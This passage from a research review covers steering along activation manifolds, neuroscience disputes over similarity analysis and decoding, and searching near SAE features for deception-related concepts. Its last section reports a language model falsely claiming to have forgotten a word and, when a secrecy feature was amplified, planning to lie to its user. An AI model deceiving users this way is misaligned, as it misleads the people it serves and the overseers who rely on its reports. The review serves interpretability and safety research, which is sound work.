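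They also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve, searched for activations that would produce it, and used $R^2$ to measure how closely those activations followed the activation curve. An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | Correlation with output distances: along the curve | …in a straight line | Straying from natural outputs: along the curve | …in a straight line | Reverse test, $R^2$: recovered path | …straight line |
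|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The approach also worked on surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long random walk through the grid. After fitting a surface to the activations, they could steer the model's position horizontally with little vertical change, and vice versa. In a small video model of a car in a valley, the activation curve folded back on itself. Distances along this curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output curve, while straight-line distances between activations had a correlation of only 0.06.

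The correlations for letters and ages are less impressive than they look, because the researchers drew both curves through the averages in the known order. Even if the lengths of the steps between successive letters varied at random between 0.5 and 1.5, independently on the two curves, distances along the curves would still have a correlation of about 0.98, because A is more steps from Z than from B on both curves.

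The steering comparison, too, favours the curve partly because of how the curve is built. The curve passes through averages of the model's actual activations, so the model's outputs should look natural at least at those points. Both routes end at the same activation, so taking the curve has no benefit if the only goal is to make the model answer "Friday".

The reverse test is more convincing because the search did not use the activation curve. However, the researchers confined the search to the 32 dimensions in which the activations varied most, which excluded most of the other activations that could produce the same outputs. The test shows that a path near the curve can produce the right outputs, but a path far from it might too.

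Most of these researchers work at Goodfire, a company that develops methods of this kind. In *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the company promotes manifold geometry as a "practical blueprint" for steering. Much of the other evidence for manifolds in language models comes from Goodfire, so independent tests are especially valuable.

### Belief manifolds

The curve has a clearer advantage when the goal is an intermediate value. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), another Goodfire study, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. Its activations for different means formed a smooth curve, which the researchers call a belief manifold because it tracks what the model has inferred about the numbers. A second, roughly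 perpendicular curve tracked the standard deviation.

The researchers then tried to move the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500 while keeping its estimate of the standard deviation at 100. They first steered in a straight line towards the average activation for a mean of 700. When the estimated mean reached 500, the predictions were far too spread out, so steering this way had also changed the model's belief about the standard deviation. Steering along the curve kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

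They also trained probes to recognise particular means. The probes' directions changed gradually as the mean increased, so a high cosine between two probes indicated that they detected similar means. But a probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the range. Each part of the range had a direction that worked there, but no single direction worked for the whole range.

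An independent reproduction confirmed the shape of the curves and the steering result. However, some of the cosines between trained probes and probes estimated from those for neighbouring means were substantially lower than published, even with the original researchers' code. It also found that an apparent drop in the probes' dimensionality at the last layer depended on the training algorithm. Neither problem affects steering along the activation curve, which uses average activations rather than probes.

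### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A fitted curve includes points that the researchers never observed. Engels and colleagues noticed that the activations for days of the week formed seven clusters with nothing between them. But they also found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

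Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in *Spokes, not a Ring* and found little support for it. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B around the circle at layer 28, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done, the outputs changed smoothly. At layer 2, the outputs barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. The change at layer 28 may therefore be smooth because little computation remains after that layer.

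Gupta and colleagues also used the Jacobian to measure how strongly layer 28 responds to small changes at layer 2. The response was weakest at the seven days and stronger in the gaps between them. This pattern continued inside and outside the circle, so the regions of weak response looked like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier experiments suggest that networks respond weakly to small changes around activations they normally produce. If so, the network probably does not normally produce activations in the gaps. Gupta and colleagues caution that measuring the response is not yet an established way to test this.

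Three further experiments looked for something that might fill the gaps:

- **Time of day.** Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along an "early–late" direction outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours.
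- **Uncertainty.** Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the activation towards the centre along one day's spoke, with little movement around the circle.
- **Ordinary text.** In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, the preceding words mostly shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this shared shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

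These results suggest that the arcs between the days come from the curve-fitting, though the order of the days is real. Discrete regions may be common, since *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that activations for different languages also fall into separate regions where small changes have little effect.

Weekdays are a poor test of continuity, however, because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday. The belief manifold is a better test, because a list of numbers can have any mean between 300 and 350. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

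### A circle that does not do the arithmetic

A model may use information from a circle without calculating by moving around that circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model combines the two inputs at layer 18, at the last token of the question, but a circle for the answer does not reliably appear there until layers 22 to 25. This suggests that the model does not find the answer by rotating August halfway around the circle of months.

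Instead, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, which tended to make the model answer "February". When they copied from a month question into an addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never gave a month. The same 28 neurons at layer 18 did the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

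This fits with the experiments of Engels and colleagues, who changed the starting day before the model did the addition. Their intervention shows that the circle carries the input, but doesn't show how the model uses it. Geometry does matter for the sum, which the model represents with circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Moving around those circles changed the answers, although the researchers had to enlarge the circles tenfold. A researcher who saw only the twelve-month circle would have identified the concept correctly but guessed the wrong calculation.

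### How dictionary features cover a curve

An SAE has to build curves out of straight directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two clean ways to do this. In the first, a small group of features spans the flat space that contains the curve, and the whole group is active at every point. For a circle, two perpendicular features, which have a decoder cosine of 0, can span the plane. In the second, each feature covers one stretch of the curve. Features for distant stretches have low or negative decoder cosines and are never active together.

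In Llama 3.1 8B, the SAEs used a mixture of the two, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. The SAEs spread each curve over more features than it needed, and the features covered overlapping stretches of the curve. For years, some features were active for a particular last digit, while others carried information about the decade. For temperature, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows a feature for cold weather at one end of the curve and one for extreme heat at the other. The labels of these two features are accurate but don't indicate that both belong to the same curve.

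Bhalla and colleagues tested which measures could recover such groups. They took nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature, and compared every pair using five measures. Decoder similarity did not separate the three groups. The two best measures used the features' activity. One was how often a feature is active when another is, and the other was the coupling between two features in an Ising model. This model, which comes from physics, estimates how much one feature's activity raises or lowers the chance that another is active, after accounting for all the other features.

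The Ising model has the advantage of linking features that activate together much less often than chance would predict. Two tiles of the same curve may have a co-activation of 0, just like two unrelated rare features, but the tiles' co-activation is further below the level expected by chance. When the researchers applied the model to a larger dictionary without labels, it recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as an unexpected one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

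Nine features are too few to show that decoder similarity usually fails, and Engels and colleagues used it to find circles. The two results are compatible if decoder similarity works mainly when many features lie along a curve, each close to the next. Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping features after training as an unreliable workaround, and Goodfire is developing new architectures to find manifolds directly.

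### Concepts without a known order

The language-model steering experiments relied on concepts whose values have a known arrangement, such as the calendar or the number line. Researchers used that arrangement to decide which average came next on the curve. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the activation manifold without labels, but it still measures success against the kind of output curve that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted through known concepts.

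Their tasks were also unusual because the possible answers were the concept's own values. A model asked for a day produces a probability for each day, which gives the researchers an output curve to compare with the activations. Refusal and sycophancy show up over whole responses and can't be measured with a short list of tokens. Wurgaft and colleagues say their approach has yet to be tested on such concepts.

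It is also unclear how much curved steering would add for them. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists refusal, personality and factual accuracy among the concepts that researchers already control by adding a fixed vector. Large steering vectors do damage a model's output, and *Why Steering Works* (2026) models this as the activation moving away from a manifold. But it assumes no particular shape for the manifold, so it can't be used to choose which curve to follow.

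For deception, researchers would first need examples of intermediate values, and it is not obvious what lies halfway between an honest answer and a deceptive one. Examples of only the two extremes give two average activations, which are not enough to determine the curve because infinitely many curves pass through any two points.

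## What neuroscientists dispute about geometry and function

Neuroscientists treat the activity of *n* recorded neurons as a point in an *n*-dimensional space, much as interpretability researchers treat a layer's activations. They have argued for years about whether they can infer what a brain region does from distances in that space, from the information a classifier can decode from it, or from the surfaces on which activity lies.

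### How similarity analysis works

Two brains, or a brain and an artificial network, have no units in common, so researchers have no obvious way to compare their activity unit by unit. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead compares the distances between activity patterns within each system. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes the procedure. For each system, researchers record the activity pattern that each stimulus produces, then measure how different each pair of patterns is, often as 1 minus their correlation. They put the results in a table called the representational dissimilarity matrix, then correlate the entries in one system's matrix with the matching entries in the other's.

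Suppose a system with two neurons responds to a cat, a dog and a car with (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 4). The distances are 1 for cat and dog, 3 for cat and car, and 3.16 for dog and car. A second system has three neurons and responds to the same three things with (2, 2, 2), (2, 2, 4) and (2, 8, 2). Its distances are 2, 6 and 6.32, exactly twice as large, so the two distance matrices have a correlation of 1. This comparison doesn't require matching neurons in one system to neurons in the other.

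Kriegeskorte and Kievit argue that the geometry of a brain region's activity matters because other regions have to read that activity. Many arrangements of activity patterns allow a classifier to separate two categories. But if the patterns for one category form a tight cluster, a later region can easily group them and ignore their differences.

Brain recordings contain such contrasts. In one study that Kriegeskorte and Kievit review, researchers could decode which colour a person was viewing from the primary visual cortex (V1), but the distances between the activity patterns for different colours matched how similar the colours look only in a later area, V4. In macaques, activity in one set of face-selective areas clusters by the angle of the face, while an area further forward responds similarly to the same individual from different angles. A test of whether a classifier can tell two stimuli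 apart would miss these differences.

### The same outputs from different distances

The case against reading function from these distances is clearest in a network simple enough to analyse completely. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, so that the output is $W_2W_1x$ and the hidden activation is $W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

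$$W_2W_1x = (W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x.$$

The first layer can therefore distort the hidden activations in any invertible way, as long as the second layer undoes the distortion. Distances between the hidden activations stay the same for every pair of inputs only if $Q$ is a rotation or reflection.

For example, take a network that copies its two-number input to its output, and let both weight matrices be the identity. A second network uses

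$$Q = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -10\\ 0 & 10\end{pmatrix}.$$

The table compares their hidden activations for the inputs *a* = (1, 0), *b* = (0, 1) and *c* = (−1, 0).

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activation for *b* | (0, 1) | (1, 0.1) |
| Distance from *a* to *b* | 1.41 | 0.10 |
| Distance from *b* to *c* | 1.41 | 2.00 |
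| Distance from *a* to *c* | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Change in output if the second hidden unit is off by 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

In the first network, *b* is equally far from *a* and *c*. In the second, it is 20 times as far from *c* as from *a*. The two sets of distances correlate at only 0.50, although the networks give identical outputs for every input.

The reverse can also happen. If one changes only $W_2$, the hidden activations stay exactly the same while the network computes something else.

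Braun and colleagues worked out the full set of weights that solve a given task. In much of this set, the hidden activations are almost arbitrary. For a task about a hierarchy of items, they found a perfect solution whose hidden activations form the outline of an elephant. When they moved networks at random through such solutions, the RSA correlation between the networks rose and fell unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function.

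Robustness to noise in the weights can restore the link between geometry and function, but robustness to noise in the inputs does not. Input noise affects the two example networks equally, because its effect on the output depends only on the product $W_2W_1$. Weight noise affects the second network more, because that network multiplies a small difference by 10, along with any error in it. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions most robust to weight noise all have the same matrix of similarities between inputs, which is determined by the task's data. Solutions that perform well on new data can have different matrices.

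As in Steck and colleagues' recommender systems, penalising large weights removes most of the freedom to distort the hidden activations. Many training methods favour small weights, so real networks may often have little of this freedom. Even then, minimising the hidden activations and the second layer's weights gives one similarity matrix, while minimising both layers' weights can give another. Two networks with the same function can therefore still have an imperfect RSA score.

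Braun and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted digit for any training image. They had to optimise deliberately for this arrangement, whereas ordinary training from small weights had produced activations that reflected the digit classes. The experiment proves that such strange solutions exist in nonlinear networks, but it doesn't show that training often finds them.

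### One code, two geometries

Distances can also differ between two networks that do equally well on the training objective. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an example with four neurons that encode an angle, such as the direction of a moving object. The neurons' preferred angles are 90° apart, and each neuron responds to angles within 90° of its preference. Only the offset $\varphi$ of the whole set is free to vary.

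The researchers test this code with stimuli at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. If $\varphi = 0$, each stimulus activates exactly one neuron, so all four activity patterns are perpendicular and equally far apart. If $\varphi = 45°$, each stimulus activates two neurons, and neighbouring stimuli have one of these in common. In general, the cosine between the patterns for neighbouring stimuli is

$$\sin\varphi\,\cos\varphi,$$

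which rises from 0 to 0.5 as the offset goes from 0° to 45°. The cosine for opposite stimuli is always 0. The distances therefore reveal the circular order of the stimuli at one offset and no order at all at the other. A linear readout can recover the angle perfectly in both cases.

Rotating the test stimuli along with the neurons would make the difference disappear. The two codes are the same apart from which angles they favour, so the result is partly a warning about relying on a few test stimuli. With more neurons, the choice of offset also matters less. For this kind of neuron, the cosine varies with the offset by at most

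$$\frac{2}{n}\tan\frac{\pi}{n},$$

where *n* is a multiple of 4. The variation is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen.

A large network can still behave like a small one. When Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained networks with 15 hidden neurons, a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons. In other runs, noisy training aligned the neurons along four directions. Narrow tuning also preserves the effect, because fewer neurons respond to any one stimulus.

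The researchers then trained 1,000 networks to compress and rebuild rotated copies of one handwritten character. The similarity between two test images varied with each network's offset (correlation 0.76), but the reconstruction error did not (0.03). Networks with different offsets also scored lower on centred kernel alignment (CKA), a method related to RSA that compares inner products instead of distances. Someone comparing these networks could mistake an arbitrary offset for a difference in what the networks had learned.

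### Networks that similarity analysis cannot tell apart

The opposite error is to miss a real difference. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. They gave some an extra training objective that pushed hidden neurons with the same preferred digit to respond alike, so that neurons specialised. Both kinds of network classified about 98.5% of digits correctly. The table compares 20 networks of each kind.

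| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialists |
|---|---|---|
| RSA score against ordinary networks | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA score against ordinary networks | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity in how the neurons are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

RSA and CKA scores were essentially the same, although the neurons' roles had changed. To detect that change, Bertram and colleagues represented each neuron, rather than each stimulus, as a point whose coordinates are that neuron's responses to the stimuli. They then compared the shapes of the two clouds of neurons.

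The result follows partly from RSA's purpose, which is to compare distances between stimuli. Rotating activation space leaves those distances unchanged, but it can turn specialised neurons into neurons that each respond to a mixture of digits, so RSA can't detect this kind of specialisation. Ignoring rotations helps when studying what a whole layer encodes, but it is a serious limitation when tracing a circuit through particular neurons.

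The difference in accuracy on blurred digits is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what the networks do. But it is only 3.6 percentage points, and both kinds of network did poorly. Any similarity score also depends on the stimuli used to calculate it, and two networks can be similar on clear digits but differ on blurred ones. Bertram and colleagues recommend measuring how a system's neurons are organised as well as what one can read from them, but they do not conclude that RSA is invalid.

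### What a linear reader can use

The best defence of similarity analysis is a precise account of what its scores measure. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) imagine giving each stimulus a random target number. For each of two systems, they find the linear decoder that best predicts these numbers, with a penalty for large weights. They then measure how well the two decoders' outputs agree. The CKA score is exactly this agreement, averaged over all such sets of targets and scaled to run from 0 to 1.

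This result helps explain the two networks in the worked example. The second network keeps *a* and *b* only 0.1 apart, so a decoder needs large weights to separate them. A decoder with a penalty on large weights will therefore recover less of that distinction from the second network than from the first. The CKA score of 0.79 for the three inputs reflects this difference.

A related measure based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) comes from the same calculation, but penalizes the size of the decoder's output instead of its weights. It gives the two networks a score of 1 because any invertible distortion leaves the score unchanged. Both scores are correct, but CCA compares what a linear decoder could extract with weights of any size, while CKA compares what it could extract with small weights. Large weights also magnify errors in the hidden activations, which is why Braun and colleagues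 found that noise in the weights links geometry to function.

Harvey and colleagues also prove that two systems' decoders must agree closely on average if the Procrustes distance between the systems is small. This distance measures how far apart two sets of activations remain after the best possible rotation. Decoders can still agree closely when the distance is large, especially if the two systems differ a little in many dimensions.

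Averaging over random targets can hide an important difference between two systems. Most random targets don't correspond to any information an animal or a network needs. Two systems could match on nearly all of them and still differ on the one distinction that controls behaviour. Harvey and colleagues suggest choosing particular targets as a possible alternative.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, tested the link on particular tasks with a method called stitching. They fed one image network's activations through a simple trained map into the later layers of another network, then measured how much of its accuracy the second network kept. Because a layer with more information can often replace one with less, they did this in both directions and used the worse result.

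Researchers compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 networks. As the activations of two layers came closer to predicting each other perfectly, the chance that stitching (feeding one network's activations into the other through a learned layer) preserved over 95% of the accuracy approached 100%. However, stitching often worked just as well for layers with low similarity, because the networks had to agree only on the information needed for the task. Similar geometry was therefore sufficient for similar function, but not necessary. In fully connected networks, RSA scores explained 91% of the variance in how well one layer's activations, once rotated and rescaled, predicted the other's.

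Braun and colleagues' finding that identical hidden activations can have different functions does not contradict this, because the two studies define function differently. Braun and colleagues define it as what the network computes with its existing second layer. For Almudévar and Ortega, it is what a suitable reader could compute from the activations, and part of that reader is a map they train. By their definition, two layers with identical activations have the same function even if one network ignores information that the other uses.

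The guarantee also holds strictly only when each layer's activations fully determine the other's. If they explain 99% of the variance, the remaining 1% might still contain what a task needs. All the networks were image classifiers, and none was a transformer, the design used in current language models.

### Decodable information that nothing uses

To make this defence, Harvey and colleagues assume that what a linear decoder can read is a reasonable guide to function. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, attack this assumption, which they call the decoder's dictum. The dictum is that being able to decode information from neural activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. In their usage, a representation must play a role in the system because of the information it carries.

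There is a serious argument for the dictum. Activity in the retina already contains all the visual information the brain will get, so finding that information in a later region reveals little about the region's function. The format of the information, however, changes from one region to the next. A neuron roughly computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear classifier does, so a single later neuron could in principle read any property that a linear classifier can.

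Ritchie and colleagues accept that linear classifiers are biologically plausible, but reply that a classifier's weights are fitted to whatever differs between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses that difference. For example, researchers can decode the orientation of a striped pattern from functional MRI scans of V1. But each point in a scan covers more than 2 mm, while the columns of neurons that encode orientation in humans are about 2 mm apart. The classifier may instead be detecting the stripes' edges, or biases in how V1 maps the visual field, so the decoding may not be evidence that V1 represents orientation, even though it does.

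Trusting only the regions with the best decoding doesn't solve the problem. In one study that Ritchie and colleagues discuss, a classifier identified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Most neurons in MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Poor decoding also doesn't show that a region lacks the information. Scans of one face-selective area in macaques did not reveal which individual the animal was viewing, although recordings from single neurons there did.

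A better defence of decoding links it to behaviour. In one experiment where people had to tell shapes apart, researchers could decode the shape's category from a higher visual area when people answered correctly but not when they made mistakes. They could decode it from earlier visual areas in both cases. This suggests that only the higher area's information guided the answers. Ritchie and colleagues still consider such evidence insufficient, because a region's activity may correlate with the information that controls behaviour without being its source.

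They propose giving geometry a larger role. Researchers would start from a psychological theory of how people use distances, then test its predictions on distances in neural activity. For example, people should be quicker to categorise a stimulus that lies far from the boundary between two categories, which can't be predicted from a classifier's accuracy alone. Two studies found this pattern when they measured distance from a classifier's boundary in brain activity.

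In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2026), Pohl, Walker and colleagues distinguish the claims that such arguments conflate. They write $s$ for the feature of interest, $r$ for the neural response and $n$ for any other feature. Entropy, $H$, measures uncertainty about a quantity, and mutual information, $I$, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

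| Property | Question | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | How much can one learn about the feature from the response? | $I(s;r)/H(s)$ |
| Specificity | How much of the response's variation does the feature explain? | $I(s;r)/H(r)$ |
| Invariance | For a given value of the feature, does the response ignore other features? | $1 - I(n;r\mid s)/H(r\mid s)$ |
| Functionality | Do later processes use the response as information about the feature? | Best tested by intervention |

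Pohl and colleagues use the example of a brain response to ripe and unripe apples. Suppose half the apples are ripe and, independently, half are red, and the response has a different value for each of the four combinations. Ripeness can be read from the response without error, so sensitivity is 1. But ripeness accounts for only one of the response's two bits of variation, so specificity is 0.5. Among apples of the same ripeness, colour explains all the variation, so invariance is 0. A decoder trained on ripeness would score 100%, but that score would not show that the response also depends on colour.

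None of the first three measures shows that the brain uses the response. Pohl and colleagues point out that activity might spill over from a region that matters into one that doesn't. Activity in the second region would then predict both the apple's ripeness and the decision to eat it without influencing the decision. The same objection applies to the link between distance and reaction time, since that link would also appear in a region that passively copies another.

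Interventions can show whether the brain uses a region's activity. When researchers electrically stimulated neurons in monkeys' area MT that prefer one direction of motion, the monkeys' reports shifted towards that direction. Damage to MT impaired the perception of motion. These experiments establish that the brain uses MT's activity, even though motion had been easier to decode from scans of V1. They don't rule out a role for V1, which would need its own test.

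The dispute closely matches the one over probes in language models, which can detect a concept almost perfectly and still steer the model badly.

### Manifolds and the circuits behind them

A neural manifold, like the manifolds in language models, is a surface on which activity stays, usually with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. *Neural manifolds*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine *The Transmitter* by a researcher who favours the idea, compares it to a bowl. The bowl sits in three-dimensional space, but two coordinates specify any point on it.

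Neuroscientists disagree about whether such surfaces explain anything. Perich and Narain write in *A neural manifold view of the brain* that manifolds describe "a meaningful biological entity", the collective states possible for a population of neurons. Both the connections between neurons and the animal's behaviour limit these states.

Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023), in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, object that manifolds "provide only a descriptive model of neural computation". They argue that researchers can't derive testable predictions from a manifold unless they connect it to causes. Different circuits can also produce the same manifold. For example, the activity of neurons that track which way an animal is facing forms a ring in activation space. Models can produce this ring with excitation between neighbouring neurons, or with inhibition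 between these neurons and others that respond to turning.

The fruit fly provides the strongest evidence for both sides. Theorists had proposed a ring of neurons in which those with similar preferred directions excite one another and inhibition suppresses the rest, leaving a single "bump" of activity. Other neurons would move the bump around the ring as the animal turns. More than 20 years later, researchers mapped the fly's connections and found this arrangement, including the neurons that move the bump. When researchers used light to create a second bump, the first disappeared, as the theory predicts.

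The fly's ring was a clue to the mechanism, which researchers confirmed by measuring the connections and intervening. Mice have a similar ring of activity, but their neurons are not laid out in a circle, and Langdon and colleagues report that no one has found the exact circuit. They want researchers to keep using manifolds but stop treating them as a complete explanation.

Defenders can reply that some manifolds persist when behaviour changes. The Transmitter's *Neural population-based approaches have opened new windows into neural computations and behavior*, a second essay in favour, notes that the ring in rodents and a doughnut-shaped surface for location remain during sleep. A sleeping animal isn't turning or exploring, so the shapes can't simply mirror its movements. This suggests that a neural circuit produces the shapes, but it doesn't identify which one.

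### Preparing to move without moving

The most cited success of this approach concerns why an animal's arm stays still while the animal prepares to move it. Many of the same motor cortex neurons are active during both preparation and movement, so if their activity drives the muscles, the arm should move during preparation.

Kaufman and colleagues offered an answer in 2014, according to The Transmitter. During preparation, activity changes along some dimensions, and during movement it spreads into others perpendicular to them. Neuroscientists call the preparatory dimensions output-null because changes along them cancel out before reaching the muscles.

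Suppose a muscle's force is the firing rate of one neuron minus that of another. If both rates rise from 10 to 20 during preparation, the force stays at 0. If the rates then become 25 and 15 during movement, the force is 10. The rates change along the direction (1, 1) during preparation and along the perpendicular direction (1, −1) during movement, although both neurons change their firing rates in each phase.

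Output-null dimensions are the null space of the muscles' response, just as a language model's Jacobian has a null space. The arm stays still because of how the activity relates to the readout, not because preparation and movement are at right angles. If the force were twice the first rate minus the second, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) would still be perpendicular, but activity along either one would move the arm. The output-null direction would be (1, 2), only 18° from (1, 1). A researcher who measured the angles without knowing the readout could not tell whether activity along a given direction would move the arm.

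Researchers usually have to estimate an animal's readout from recordings. A brain-computer interface removes this uncertainty because the experimenters decide how recorded activity moves a cursor on a screen. They can then change that rule and see whether the animal adapts. A monkey should have trouble with a rule that requires activity outside a manifold if the manifold reflects a real limit on the neurons, but not if it is only a by-product of the original task.

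According to The Transmitter, Sadtler and colleagues used this method to show that manifolds constrain how monkeys can change their neural activity. The experiment answers part of Langdon and colleagues' objection because it tests a causal prediction derived from the manifold. But it changes the readout rather than the neurons, so it shows that a limit exists without identifying which connections impose it.

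Brain-computer interfaces also illustrate the argument against the decoder's dictum. Ritchie and colleagues point out that the engineers who build them can use any signal that moves the cursor well, whether or not the brain uses it for the same purpose.

### From brains to language models

Objections to RSA don't automatically apply to the cosine between two dictionary features, because the two methods compare different things.

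| | RSA | Decoder similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Objects compared | Distances between responses to stimuli | Two learned directions |
| Systems involved | Usually two | Usually one |
| Depends on the choice of stimuli | Yes | Not directly, once training is finished |
| Changes if one rotates activation space | No | No |
| Takes later layers into account | No | No |

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth's result is about test stimuli and has no direct counterpart for two fixed decoder directions. Almudévar and Ortega found that two whole layers with nearly the same geometry can support the same tasks. This is some reason to trust close matches between complete sets of activations, but no reason to expect two neighbouring features in one dictionary to do the same thing.

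The argument from $Q$ carries over more directly, since Yao and colleagues raise the same objection about angles inside attention heads. Bertram and colleagues' alternative also has a counterpart, since comparing neurons by the stimuli that activate them is close to measuring co-activation.

The larger difference is that researchers can test a language model more directly than a brain. Neuroscientists often rely on geometry because they can record only some of the neurons, don't know the readout and can rarely change one pattern of activity while holding everything else fixed. In a language model whose weights are available, researchers can record every unit, calculate the Jacobian and run the same prompt again with one direction removed. They have already tested manifolds by steering a model along a fitted curve of activations, which is seldom possible in an animal. Experiments can therefore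 usually settle disagreements about whether close directions in a language model share a function.

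## Searching near a known feature for safety-relevant concepts

A researcher who has found one dictionary feature for deception can look for more by ranking other features by their decoder similarity to it. This needs no new data, and the top-ranked features often concern the same topic. For safety purposes, researchers also need to know whether those features affect the model's behaviour and whether the search has missed any relevant ones. Decoder similarity provides limited evidence about the features' effects on behaviour and almost none about whether the search is complete.

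### The procedure

The researcher starts the search by choosing a seed feature and ranking the other features by decoder similarity to it. The researcher then reads the texts that most activate the highest-ranked features, and steers with or ablates the promising ones. Reading and intervening take nearly all the effort.

The choice of seed limits what the search can find. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. A deception feature may reflect only knowledge about lies. The paper's "treacherous turns" feature, for example, is active on texts about companies that change course once a deal is done and prosecutors who can break their word. Neighbours of such a seed are likely to concern betrayal too, but they may not be active when the model itself betrays someone.

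Lim and colleagues found that nearest neighbours in one dictionary are rarely active on the same tokens. Ablating a candidate on texts that activate the seed will therefore usually change nothing, even if the candidate matters on other texts. It is better to ablate the candidate on texts where it is active, or to steer with it.

Either test also needs a comparison with random directions or features. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* cites a 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues that SAEs with frozen random encoders and decoders did about as well at causal editing as fully trained ones. A successful intervention is therefore weak evidence that the search found anything better than a random feature.

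### What Anthropic found in 2024

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic did much to popularise feature neighbourhoods. They trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of the commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Near a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, they found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and features for tourist regions abroad, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. They concluded that distance between decoder directions "maps roughly onto relatedness in concept space".

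This evidence is about topics. It is also informal, because Templeton and colleagues described a few neighbourhoods in detail but did not report what share of a feature's nearest neighbours were related to it. The neighbourhood of an immunology feature also contained a cluster of features for legal and social immunity, which would be false alarms for a researcher looking for medical features. Other neighbours may be fragments of one concept. For example, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary split into two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

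The study also reported features for security flaws, backdoors, sycophantic praise, secrecy and biological weapons. Raising a feature's activity often changed the model's output to match the feature's concept. When the researchers held the secrecy feature at five times its highest observed level, the model produced a plan to lie to the user. But they cautioned that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety".

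Decoder similarity seems to have played a small part in finding these features. The researchers mainly ran prompts about a concept and looked at which features were active, often removing those also active on contrasting prompts. They found the security-flaw feature by training a linear classifier on feature activity for secure and vulnerable code. They mention that searching nearest neighbours uncovered "some interesting features", but they don't attribute any particular safety-relevant feature to this method.

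A neighbour search might well have missed one relevant feature. When the researchers asked the model to forget a word, it falsely claimed to have done so. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. Raising this feature to twice its highest activation made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

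Templeton and colleagues mapped the neighbourhood of the internal-conflict feature. They found features for balancing trade-offs, opposing principles, legal conflict, reluctance and guilt, but they mention none for lying or honesty. They don't give the cosine between the internal-conflict and honesty features, so the two might still be fairly close, but nothing in the published neighbourhood would have led a researcher from one to the other.

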